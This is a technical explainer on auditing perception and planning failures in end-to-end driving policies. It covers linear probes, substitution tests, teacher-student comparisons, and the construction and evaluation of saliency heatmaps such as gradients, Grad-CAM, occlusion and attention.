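Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found this kind of failure in Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that also writes out its reasoning. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's features, separated the two kinds of scene with an area under the curve of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model produced paths that entered the obstacle's space. At 8 metres, most of the paths slowed nearly to a stop, but too late.

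Its successor, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), released in August, is a much more elaborate version of the auxiliary head. It has 34 billion parameters and returns a path, a written explanation, and answers to questions about the scene. It can also draw boxes around the objects mentioned in an answer. An auditor can ask which objects should affect the car's behaviour and check the boxes against ground truth.

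NVIDIA reports an average IoU of 0.71 for these boxes, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general vision-language model. A box of the right size has an IoU of 0.71 if it is shifted sideways by 17% of its width. The similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers was 0.652, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL. NVIDIA produced these figures itself, using an internal set of about 8,000 question-answer pairs, and doesn't give precision or recall. It also reports the same two similarity scores for a different task, labelling clips, so it isn't clear what they measure.

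Even an accurate answer may not describe what produced the path. NVIDIA's example code answers questions in a separate run from the one that produces the path, and uses a rear telephoto camera instead of the front one. The grounding example uses the same cameras as the path, so it's a better choice for an audit. The labelling tool is a poor choice because by default it also receives the car's future path, so it can explain a decision in hindsight.

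The written explanation also seems to have little effect on the path, at least in Alpamayo 1.5. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from lengthways to broadside, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so they treat this as supporting evidence rather than a clean test. The newer model may not have the same fault, but its answers need the same check.

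The model answering the questions may also not be the one in the car. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, Alpamayo models are teacher models that run in the cloud, and developers distil them into smaller student models for the vehicle. A correct answer from the teacher doesn't show that the student perceives the same object.

### Substitution tests

To find out whether perception caused a failure, an auditor can run a substitution test, which repeats the scene but gives the planner the true objects instead of the detected ones. If the failure disappears, detection errors contributed to it. If it remains, better detection alone would not have prevented it.

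*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) ran two planners on ground-truth objects for 16 seconds at a time. A run succeeded if the car stayed on the road and had no at-fault collision, rule violation or stall. The rule-based PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of runs, and the learned Diffusion Planner in 56.8%. Even with a perfect detector, limited to what the cameras cover, the Diffusion Planner would therefore fail in about 43% of runs.

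The test can also keep the perception and replace the planner. Look froze UniAD's perception and gave its output to sixteen textbook planners in HUGSIM, whose images come from reconstructed real drives. The best planner searches for a path that the car can physically drive, then optimises the motion along it. It raised the benchmark score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. In one scene, a car stands 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner hits it after four seconds, but the textbook planner treats the detected car as an obstacle and passes on the left.

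UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the textbook planner completed the route in 31 of them. Look concludes that UniAD's planner was to blame for those 31 crashes. That is probably right for most of them, but the test was closed-loop, so a planner that drives more slowly or further to the right also changes the images UniAD receives and may get better detections. The other 151 crashes aren't necessarily perception failures, because the textbook planner also has weaknesses and did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered at the ego vehicle.

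*NeuroNCAP* (2024) found that policies often made poor use of their own perception. When a final step adjusted the planned path to avoid objects the policy had detected, the collision rate fell from 88.6% to 68.7% for UniAD and from 92.5% to 50.7% for VAD, a similar policy. This correction is crude and in some runs pushed the path into the other vehicle, so the remaining crashes don't show that the policy had missed the object.

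Auditors can also add errors to the ground truth. A perception error model takes the true objects and returns the list that an imperfect detector might have produced, with some boxes missing, shifted or given the wrong speed. The auditor controls the errors and doesn't need to render images or run the detector. For example, an auditor can move a cyclist's box sideways in steps of 25 centimetres to find how large an error makes the planner stop braking for the cyclist.

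Simulated errors need to resemble those of a real detector. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) fits its error model to the output of a camera and lidar detector on real recordings, then uses it in CARLA. The timing of errors is easy to get wrong. If the model drops a cyclist from each frame independently with a probability of 20%, five misses in a row occur 0.03% of the time. A real detector that misses a cyclist in one frame will often miss the same cyclist in the next, so the simple model would produce far too few long gaps.

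*EMPERROR* (2024) trains a network to imitate a particular detector, then searches the detector's plausible errors for ones that lead the planner towards a collision. This can reveal a weakness that random errors would rarely expose. An auditor can't infer from the results how often the failure would occur on the road, because the search deliberately picks out the worst cases.

An end-to-end policy may have no list of objects to replace. Cercola and colleagues instead adjusted the path generated by Alpamayo 1.5, which builds it in small steps. At each step, they pushed the path away from the obstacle's exact position without changing the network's weights. The share of paths that entered the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, so the path generator was able to produce a safe response. Because the push acts directly on the path, however, the result doesn't show how the policy would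 have driven with perfect perception.

### Teachers that receive ground truth

Many policies can be compared with the teacher they learned from, which had privileged information. The gap between the teacher's score and the camera student's score includes the effect of imperfect perception, but also much else.

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) trains a teacher by reinforcement learning on ground-truth objects and maps, and trains a student to reproduce the teacher's paths from camera images. On NAVSIM's standard test, the teacher scored 95.8 and the student 94.8. Training with 237,000 extra simulated scenes raised the student's score to 95.3. On the harder scenes of NAVSIM's second version, the student with extra data scored 57.1, compared with 55.6 for the teacher and 51.5 for the first student.

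Better perception can't explain that result, because no perception is more accurate than ground truth. The student proposes 64 paths and ranks them with a head that learned from the benchmark's scoring terms, which gives it an advantage over the teacher. The teacher's successive plans also agreed poorly with each other, which this version of the score penalises. The student could therefore have a perception problem that its other strengths offset, even if the gap in scores is one point or zero.

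*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based teacher in CARLA with students that used various sensors. On Bench2Drive, the teacher completed 96.6% of routes without an infraction, the best student 86.8%, and a student with cameras alone 79.5%. The paper attributes most of the remaining gap to the limits of imitation learning, such as distribution shift. Comparing two students with the same image network is more useful to an auditor. Adding lidar raised the success rate from 79.5% to 85.6%, so about six points came from better sensing.

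Nguyen and colleagues also show that a teacher can cause faults that look like poor perception. The usual CARLA teacher responds to road users that the student's cameras cannot see, so the student is given examples of braking without a visible cause. They restricted the teacher to what the sensors could plausibly detect and made it drive more cautiously near visible hazards. The driving score of a student with the same architecture then rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on long routes, though the teacher drove no better than before.

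For a single failure, it's best to compare the student policy with a teacher that has ground truth, starting both from the same position. In *OPTED* (2026), such a teacher supplies the correct action for situations that the student's own driving has led to. An auditor can do something similar by placing the teacher where the student was a second before the crash. If the teacher doesn't brake either, missing objects are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

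### Locating the fault

Four checks together narrow down where a failure began. The table assumes that the car had time to slow for an object but did not.

| Visible in the policy's input? | Found by a separate detector? | Decoded from the policy's features? | Slows when given ground truth? | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | sensor coverage, or something in the way |
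| yes | no | no | yes | image too poor, or an unusual object |
| yes | yes | no | yes | the policy's perception |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | what the planner receives or uses from perception |
| yes | yes | yes | no | the planner |
| yes | yes | no | no | perception and planner |

The two errors in the last row can occur in the same run without one causing the other. *VLAN* (2026), which studies accessible navigation rather than driving, sorts its runs by whether the model named the right obstacle and whether its action succeeded. It treats the number of runs where the model failed at both only as an upper limit on the failures that perception could explain.

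In an invented case, a policy drives through CARLA at 10 metres per second behind a cyclist riding at 4 metres per second in the same lane. It never slows down, and it hits the cyclist. From 20 metres back, it could have matched the cyclist's speed before reaching the cyclist by braking gently, at 6² / (2 × 20) = 0.9 metres per second squared. The policy has a detection head, and its planner receives the head's boxes and speed estimates along with the features.

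The auditor examines the 40 frames in which the gap shrinks from 32 metres to 20. The instance mask shows the cyclist in all 40, a separate detector finds the cyclist in 37, and the policy's own head places the cyclist within half a metre in 34. When the auditor replaces the head's output with ground truth and reruns the scene, the car slows down this time. These results match the fourth row of the table.

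To find out which part of the ground truth made the difference, the auditor corrects one property at a time. Correcting only the speed makes the car brake, but correcting only the position does not. The head had estimated the cyclist's speed at 9 metres a second, and matching by overlap had counted every box with that error as correct. The gap therefore appeared to be closing at 1 metre a second instead of 6, so the planner did not brake.

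If the car had not slowed even with ground truth, the auditor would have needed a control before blaming the planner, because this planner also receives the features and might not use the boxes at all. As a control, the auditor could insert the box of a stationary lorry directly ahead. If the car didn't brake for that either, replacing the cyclist's box would not have been a valid test of the planner.

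## How is an attention heatmap of a driving policy made?

A heatmap gives each part of a policy's input a score for its importance to the output. Software usually draws the scores as colours over the camera image, with red for the highest. A detection head can show that the policy located a cyclist, and a heatmap is supposed to show how much that cyclist mattered to the policy's braking. People often call heatmaps attention maps, but most methods for making them don't use a network's attention weights. The methods compute different quantities, so two correctly computed heatmaps of the same policy in the same frame can differ.

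### Choosing the output to explain

Most methods explain a single number, y, which the auditor has to choose. The choice was easy with PilotNet, an NVIDIA steering network, because in 2017 its only output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius. By the time of *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), it output a whole trajectory. An auditor can reduce a trajectory to one number by taking the distance it covers in four seconds, which reflects braking, or its sideways offset after two seconds, which reflects steering.

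The two choices can give very different maps. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb of a road with clear lane markings. Masking the pedestrian lengthens the planned path by 12 metres but shifts it sideways by only 0.1 metres. Masking the nearest lane line lengthens the path by 0.5 metres and shifts it sideways by 0.8 metres. The braking map is therefore bright on the pedestrian, and the steering map is bright on the lane line. Someone who looked only at the steering map might wrongly report that the policy does not respond to pedestrians.

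If the policy ranks candidate paths, it's usually better to explain the difference between two candidates' scores than one score alone. For example, fog may lower every candidate's score by the same amount. That doesn't change which path the policy picks, but the fog would still show up in a heatmap of any single score.

The methods also differ in cost and detail, and two of them don't use the chosen output at all:

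| Method | Work beyond the policy's normal forward pass | Depends on the chosen output? | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | one backward pass | yes | one pixel |
| Grad-CAM | a backward pass as far as one layer | yes | one cell of that layer's grid |
| VisualBackProp | less than a forward pass | no | nearly one pixel |
| Relevance propagation | one backward pass with special rules | yes | one pixel |
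| Occlusion | one forward pass for each masked patch | yes | one patch |
| Attention weights | almost none | no, unless each output has its own attention layer | one image patch or road user |

### Input gradients

The gradient measures how fast y changes when one input value changes slightly:

hᵢ = | ∂y / ∂xᵢ |

Here xᵢ is one input value, such as the red value of a pixel. Training software already computes derivatives like these to adjust the network's weights, so a single backward pass gives the scores for all pixels.

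*Carl-Lead* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents gradient maps for a policy that crosses intersections in CARLA. The policy's input is a view from above with lidar returns in 25-centimetre cells, at three moments within one second. For each target speed a (0, 10, 20 or 30 km/h), the policy estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from choosing that speed in situation s, and it picks the speed with the highest estimate. The maps show the gradient of that highest Q.

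The maps cover three moments of one left turn. At the first two, the car held back for other vehicles, and the map was brightest around them. At the third, the car accelerated, and the bright areas were scattered along its route. Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy shifts its attention sensibly as the situation changes. That may be right, but the chosen speed probably changed too, in which case the third map explains a different output from the first two. To compare moments, an auditor should explain the same speed at each one.

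There is a further problem with explaining a single Q. The network computes it as:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A over all speeds

V rates the situation as a whole, and A rates each speed within it. A truck that makes the situation worse at every speed changes V, so it lights up in the map even if it doesn't affect the choice of speed. V cancels out in the difference Q(s, 10) − Q(s, 0), so a map of that difference shows only what favours creeping forward over stopping.

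Gradients also understate the influence of evidence that has already had its full effect. Many networks compute their braking output with a sigmoid, a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Its slope is b × (1 − b), where b is the braking output, so it falls from 0.25 at b = 0.5 to 0.0099 at b = 0.99. The gradient for the same pedestrian is therefore about 25 times smaller when the policy is braking hard, which is when the auditor most wants an explanation.

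Integrated gradients reduce this problem. The auditor picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

hᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t (x − x′) ) dt

Suppose a policy's braking is min(1, p + c), where p = 1 if a pedestrian is in view and c = 1 if the car ahead shows brake lights. When both cues are present, slightly reducing either one doesn't change the braking, so both gradients are zero. But on the path from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each cue therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the full braking of 1.

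The method needs a backward pass for each step along the line, and there are often several dozen steps. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the unlit side of a black car at night scores zero however much it matters.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer, meaning a layer that applies the same small filters all over the image. Each filter produces a feature map Aₖ, a coarse grid that is high wherever its pattern occurs. The method weights each feature map by its average gradient and adds them up:

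wₖ = average over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ

h = max( 0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ )

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which can make the map look more precise than it is. With an 8 by 8 grid and an 800 by 600 pixel image, each cell covers 100 by 75 pixels. The CARLA pedestrian at 20 metres is 12 pixels wide and 36 high and fills about 6% of one cell, so a bright cell can't show whether the pedestrian or the kerb next to them mattered.

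Both lines of the formula can hide features that affect steering. If positive y means right, the max removes everything that makes the policy steer left, and the auditor needs a second map for −y to see it. The averaging can also hide a whole feature. Suppose one feature map responds to lane lines. A line on the left makes the policy steer right, with a gradient of +0.5 throughout the left half of the grid, and a line on the right makes it steer left, with a gradient of −0.5 throughout the right half. The average is zero, so lane lines vanish from the heatmap even though the policy steers by them.

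*SAM* (2019) used Grad-CAM to compare two camera policies in CARLA. SAM's policy learned to copy the internal features of a network that drove from ground-truth labels. The other, a multi-task policy, learned to predict those labels while learning to drive. In a town neither policy had trained in, the heatmaps for SAM's policy were brightest on the road and sidewalk, while those for the multi-task policy were brightest on the sky and buildings. SAM's policy also completed more routes there, 62.5% compared with 55.7%.

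The paper takes the maps and scores together as evidence that the multi-task policy had learned irrelevant details. But it shows only a few maps, and the policy completed more than half its routes, which it could hardly have done if it relied mainly on sky and buildings. Both policies output steering, gas and brake, and the paper's description of the maps doesn't specify which output they explain. If they explain steering, they show little about how either policy brakes.

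In a recent example, the choice of output makes one map hard to interpret. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on single dashcam images. It predicts which of four actions are appropriate and which of 21 reasons apply, such as "obstacles on the left lane". The network contains attention modules, but the published heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, applied to an equal mix of action and reason scores:

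y = 0.5 × action score + 0.5 × reason score

In one rainy scene, the network correctly identifies an obstacle on the left but still predicts a left turn. The heatmap highlights the obstacle, and Hosseini Azad and colleagues take this to mean that the network focused on it and then decided wrongly. That conclusion doesn't follow from a heatmap of the mixed output. If the obstacle added 8 to the reason score and nothing to the action score, it would still add 4 to the mix and could look bright. A map of the left-turn score alone would show whether the obstacle affected the decision. The network only labels still images, so none of its maps shows what happens when it drives.

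### VisualBackProp and the PilotNet maps

The PilotNet maps came from a faster method, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, designed as a debugging tool that could run while the car was driving. They avoided gradients on the grounds that a large gradient can go with a small actual contribution. The method reuses the feature maps from the policy's normal forward pass:

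1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one grid.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid in the layer before it, and multiply the two cell by cell.
3. Repeat with the result until the grid reaches the size of the image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Deep layers have filtered out much of what is irrelevant, but their grids are coarse. Shallow layers have sharp grids but respond to every edge. Multiplying the deep and shallow grids keeps what is strong in both. For example, a kerb with a value of 0.9 in the deep grid and 0.3 in the shallow one gets a product of 0.27, while a sharp-edged cloud with values of 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.08.

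In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues ran the method on PilotNet's camera images. The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars but left out a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a road without markings, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge, and in another scene they highlighted the grass verge. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type the team believed was absent from the training data. To check the maps, the team shifted the highlighted regions sideways in 200 images, which changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image.

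VisualBackProp is limited because it uses only the convolutional layers. PilotNet has five of these, followed by three fully connected layers that turn the features into a steering value. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) gives this as a reason to doubt that the maps show the regions behind the output. Reversing the sign of PilotNet's last layer, for example, would make the car steer left instead of right without changing the heatmap. The method also gives only one map for both braking and steering if a policy computes them from the same convolutional layers.

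The mathematics in the 2016 paper shows a second gap. It defines a pixel's true contribution to the last convolutional layer by following every path through the network from the pixel to that layer, and multiplying the connection weights and a correction for biases along each path. VisualBackProp's score for a pixel is instead:

h = c × (pixel value) × Σ over paths of the product of activations along the path

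The constant c is the same for all pixels. The connection weights are missing, so a strongly active feature counts in full even if the next layer barely uses it.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output y and divides it among the units of the layer before, then among the units of the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels. A unit j with relevance Rⱼ passes it back in proportion to what each unit i contributed:

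Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × aᵢ wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ wₖⱼ

Here a is a unit's activation and w is the weight of a connection. If biases are ignored, the total relevance is the same in every layer. For example, if a braking unit with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from a pedestrian feature and 1 from a shadow feature, the pedestrian feature gets a relevance of 0.6 and the shadow feature gets 0.2.

The division produces very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If the pedestrian feature contributes 3 and a clear-road feature −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and the two get relevances of 24 and −23.2. The map then shows intense patches of opposite sign for an output of only 0.8. Adding a small constant to the sum shrinks these values but loses some of the relevance. With a constant of 0.1, the relevances become 12 and −11.6, which add up to 0.4 instead of 0.8. The map therefore depends on settings that somebody has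 to choose.

Bojarski and colleagues report in their 2016 paper that VisualBackProp produces maps very similar to those from relevance propagation, about ten times faster. The similarity is a little surprising, because relevance propagation starts from the steering output, which VisualBackProp never uses. Both methods may mostly trace the strong edges in the image.

### Occlusion

Occlusion is the simplest method to understand. The auditor masks one patch of the image, runs the policy again, and records the change:

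h(patch) = y(original image) − y(image with the patch masked)

In an invented case, a policy approaches a slow car with a pedestrian waiting at the right kerb, and its braking output is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor divides the image into nine patches and covers each in turn with a grey rectangle. The table gives the new braking output, with h in brackets:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
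| Top | buildings: 0.70 (0.00) | sky: 0.68 (+0.02) | buildings: 0.71 (−0.01) |
| Middle | parked van: 0.69 (+0.01) | slow car: 0.40 (+0.30) | pedestrian: 0.55 (+0.15) |
| Bottom | lane line: 0.70 (0.00) | empty road: 0.76 (−0.06) | kerb: 0.64 (+0.06) |

The slow car has the largest effect, followed by the pedestrian. The empty road has a negative score because covering it made the policy brake harder. A clear stretch of road may count against braking, or the grey rectangle itself may have looked like an obstacle. The auditor can test this by blurring the patch or filling it with road texture instead. If braking then stays at 0.70, the rectangle caused the change.

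Covering one patch at a time also understates overlapping evidence. When the auditor covers both the car and the pedestrian, braking falls by 0.65 to 0.05. Their separate scores add up to only 0.45, because either one alone keeps up some of the braking. In an extreme case, where either alone is enough for full braking, both would score zero. Covering patches in pairs solves this but takes 36 more runs for nine patches.

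Computing time rises quickly with detail. Covering an 800 by 600 image with separate patches of 40 by 40 pixels takes 300 runs. Sliding the patch in steps of 10 pixels takes 77 × 57 = 4,389 runs. At 20 milliseconds per run, a single frame takes 6 seconds for the first map and 88 seconds for the second.

Some variants hide many patches at once, at random, and score each patch by comparing the average output when it was visible with the average when it was hidden. This catches some of the overlap but adds random error. With 1,000 masks that each hide half the patches, and outputs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of each score is about 0.013, so the sky's score of 0.02 could easily be noise.

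The auditor also has to mask an object in every input where it appears. If the policy receives an earlier frame as well as the current one, as KE:SAI's does, a pedestrian masked in only one frame remains visible in the other.

### Attention weights

An attention layer combines its input elements, such as image patches or road users, into a weighted average. Each element supplies a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, both of length d, and the layer compares the keys with a query vector q:

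zᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

output = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

The attention weights αᵢ always sum to one. For example, raw scores z of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Some part of the map therefore gets high weights even when nothing in the scene matters. The policy computes these weights anyway, so making the map takes almost no extra computation.

*Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) adds an attention layer to a policy that drives from camera images in CARLA. The layer assigns weights to 48 overlapping boxes of four shapes, from half the image down to an eighth, and the policy computes the steering angle from the weighted sum of their features. Adding attention also raised the average success rate from 69% to 84%.

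The policy has a separate attention layer for each navigation command, so an auditor can keep the image fixed and change only the command. In the same scene, the "turn right" layer put most weight on the right of the image, usually the lower part, and the "turn left" layer on the left, usually the upper part. Cultrera and colleagues explain that a right turn can follow the nearby sidewalk, while a left turn has to cross the road. The policy controls only the steering, with a constant throttle that keeps the car at about 10 km/h, so a pedestrian who appears dark in these maps isn't evidence of how a policy with brakes would respond.

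Overlap between the boxes can also distort the heatmap. The smallest boxes are 150 pixels wide and start every 30 pixels, so a point halfway across the image lies in five boxes of the same row, while a point at the edge lies in one. If the display adds up the weights of all boxes that cover a pixel, the centre looks brighter than the edges even when the weights are equal.

A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the effect depends on the value being weighted too. Suppose one box has a weight of 0.6 and a value that would change the steering by 0.1 degrees at full weight. Another has a weight of 0.1 and a value that would change it by 3 degrees. The first contributes 0.06 degrees and the second 0.3, but the heatmap shows the first as six times as important.

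Three years earlier, Kim and Canny (2017) had tried to deal with this problem by combining attention with occlusion. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, they trained a steering network with an attention layer and then filtered its maps. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023), the filter draws random points from the attention map, groups them into clusters and outlines each cluster. It then masks each outlined region in the image and measures the effect on the network's accuracy. The final map keeps the regions that had an effect.

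Using 16 hours of driving data, Kim and Canny found that the network relied on many features that human drivers also use. Their filter needs only one extra run per cluster, far fewer than a full occlusion map requires. But it tests only regions that the attention map highlights, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover regions the map left out. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of influence. If the human driver went straight and masking a region moved the network's steering from 2 degrees right to 2 degrees left, the size of the error wouldn't change.

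Most transformers run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights, and people often average them to get one map. If one head gives a cyclist 0.9 and a truck 0.1, and a second head does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, and the map no longer shows that the heads have specialised. If later layers don't use the second head's output, the map also greatly overstates the truck's influence.

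*Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture* (Dahra, 2025), a small course project, displayed four attention heads separately. It used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cross a simulated intersection with 15 vehicles and no traffic lights. The agent receives seven numbers for each vehicle, such as its position and velocity, and chooses to slow down, speed up or do neither. The heatmap has a row for each head and a column for each vehicle. All four heads gave weight to the ego vehicle at every step, and the weights on other vehicles rose as those vehicles approached the intersection.

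Dahra also multiplied the attention layer's learned query and key matrices together to find which features the layer compares, but merged the four heads for simplicity, so the result doesn't show what each head does. It suggested that the layer compares velocities as well as positions. Integrated gradients, averaged over 30 episodes, instead highlighted a vehicle's presence, position and heading. Dahra treats the two results as supporting each other, but they disagree about velocity, which is important for judging whether an agent can tell a fast car from a parked one.

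Dahra's agent has only one attention layer. In a model with several, each element that reaches the last layer may already combine information from other elements. In a camera policy, for example, the patch of sky above a cyclist may contain information about the cyclist from an earlier layer. If the planner then puts a weight of 0.9 on the sky patch and 0.1 on the cyclist's, a map of the last layer makes the policy appear to rely mostly on the sky, even if it is using the information about the cyclist stored there.

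Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back through all the layers. It writes each layer's head-averaged weights as a matrix A, adds the identity matrix I to represent the part of each element that bypasses the attention layer, and multiplies the results:

rollout = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I)

Suppose the sky patch gave 80% of its first-layer attention to the cyclist's patch and 20% to itself, while the cyclist's patch attended only to itself. After the halving, the sky patch is 40% cyclist and 60% sky. The planner's weights become 0.45 for the sky patch and 0.05 for the cyclist's, with the remaining 0.5 on the planner itself. The cyclist's total is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23, and the sky's is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The ratio of sky to cyclist drops from 9:1 to nearly 1:1. Rollout still ignores the values and the layers between the attention layers, and the equal split between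 attention and bypass is only an assumption.

### How the display can mislead

The scores have to become colours, and the choices made here can change an auditor's conclusion even when the scores are correct.

**Scaling.** Many programs rescale each frame so that its highest score is 1, as the PilotNet maps do. In the occlusion example, the slow car's score of 0.30 would appear in full red. If the largest effect on an empty street a minute later were 0.003, from a lamp post, the lamp post would be just as red, and someone watching the video could wrongly conclude that it affected the policy as much as the car did. Using one scale for the whole drive avoids this, though a single extreme frame can then make all the others look blank. Capping the scale at, say, the 99th percentile helps, as does printing each frame's highest raw score beside the map.

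**Smoothing.** Blurring makes speckled gradient maps easier to read, but it also moves the bright spots. If a cyclist and a parked car are 20 pixels apart and have equally high scores, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 12 pixels merges them into one spot whose brightest point is midway between them, on empty road. Two equal peaks merge like this when they are at most two standard deviations apart.

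Some displays hide every score below a threshold. In the occlusion example, a threshold of 0.2 leaves only the slow car, while a threshold of 0.1 also keeps the pedestrian. An auditor could therefore use the same scores to report either that the policy ignores the pedestrian or that it responds to them. In the PilotNet test, Bojarski and colleagues applied a threshold and then widened the remaining regions by 30 pixels in every direction, an amount they found by trial. This turns a lane line one pixel wide into a band 61 pixels wide. The result supports the claim that the steering depends on that band, which may include more than the line.

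Rainbow colour scales jump visibly between some neighbouring colours, so a gradual change in the scores can look like the edge of an object. Scales that show only the size of a score hide whether it is positive or negative. In the occlusion example, they would give the empty road (−0.06) and the kerb (+0.06) the same colour. A scale with one colour for negative scores, another for positive scores and white for zero distinguishes the two. Red overlays are also hard to see on brake lights and red cars, so the plain image should appear next to the map.

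**Selected frames.** Carl-Lead's maps cover three moments of one turn, and SAM's comparison uses a few images. Such examples help explain a method but are weak evidence of how the policy usually behaves. If only 20% of a policy's maps looked sensible, a 1,000-frame drive would still contain about 200 sensible ones to choose from, but three frames picked at random would all look sensible less than 1% of the time. Auditors can guard against this selection bias by deciding which frames to use before they make any maps, for example every fiftieth frame plus the first frame of each braking event.

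## Do the heatmaps fall on the objects that matter?

In CARLA, an auditor can check this by counting how many highlighted pixels fall inside the simulator's object masks. This works on thousands of frames, whereas a person can judge only a few heatmaps by eye. The result depends on where the auditor draws the edge of the highlighted area, how large the objects are, and which objects count as important.

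### Three measures of overlap

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compare two sets of pixels. G is the ground-truth region, which contains the objects that a person considers important. S is the salient region, which contains the pixels that score above some threshold in the heatmap. Their three measures are:

overlap over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground-truth coverage (GTC) = |G ∩ S| / |G|

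saliency coverage (SC) = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Here G ∩ S contains the pixels in both regions, G ∪ S contains those in at least one, and the bars denote the number of pixels. GTC corresponds to a detector's recall and SC to its precision.

For the CARLA pedestrian at 20 metres, the box G covers 12 × 36 = 432 pixels. Suppose the salient region S has 1,000 pixels, 300 of them on the pedestrian. The union is 432 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,132 pixels, so IoU is 0.27, GTC is 0.69 and SC is 0.30. The heatmap covers most of the pedestrian, but 70% of the salient region lies elsewhere.

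Boggust and colleagues consider the measures together with whether the network's output was correct. In one of their examples, a network correctly recognises a locomotive although the heatmap highlights the tracks. The driving equivalent would be a policy that brakes properly for a pedestrian while its heatmap is bright only on the crossing. An auditor can sort the frames of a drive by GTC and start with those where the car braked and GTC was near zero.

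### The effect of the threshold

The threshold affects these measures as well as the look of a heatmap. The middle row of this invented example repeats the figures above:

| Pixels in S | Of these, on the pedestrian | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 420 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

For gradient maps, Boggust and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean score. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of pixels would pass, or 76,000 in CARLA's default image. SC for this pedestrian could then be at most 432/76,000, or about 0.006, even if every pixel on the pedestrian passed.

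It helps to report the measures at several thresholds, as *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) does. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) proposes two measures that need no threshold. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on G, where K is the number of pixels in G, here 432. Mass accuracy is the sum of the scores on G divided by the sum over the whole image.

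Rank accuracy and mass accuracy can also give conflicting results. If each of the pedestrian's 432 pixels scores 1 and every other pixel scores 0.01, rank accuracy is perfect. But the scores of the other 479,568 pixels add up to 4,796, so mass accuracy is only 432/5,228 = 0.08.

### Correcting for size

Large objects get high scores by chance. If S fell on random pixels, the expected SC would equal G's share of the image. That is 0.0009 for the pedestrian but 0.20 for a lorry that fills a fifth of the image. An SC of 0.30 is therefore impressive for the pedestrian and unremarkable for the lorry. Dividing by the chance level corrects for this, with N as the number of pixels in the image:

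lift = SC / (|G| / N) = |G ∩ S| × N / (|G| × |S|)

The lift is 333 for the pedestrian and 1.5 for the lorry. Dividing GTC by S's share of the image gives the same lift, so lift also corrects for heatmaps that cover objects only because they highlight much of the image.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) makes a similar correction without a threshold, by dividing the average score per pixel outside the box by the average inside. A low ratio means the heatmap concentrates on the object. The paper notes that a box around a slim, slanted object also contains a lot of background. CARLA's object masks avoid this problem.

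Beating chance is still a low standard. The pointing game, a popular test, checks only whether a heatmap's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and Arras and colleagues note that always choosing the centre of the image scores well. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found the same problem with heatmaps for a network that detects AI-generated images. A simple control map named "edge" scored 0.650 in the pointing game, and one named "center" scored 0.560. The edge map beat every actual heatmap method that returned a map for all 200 test images.

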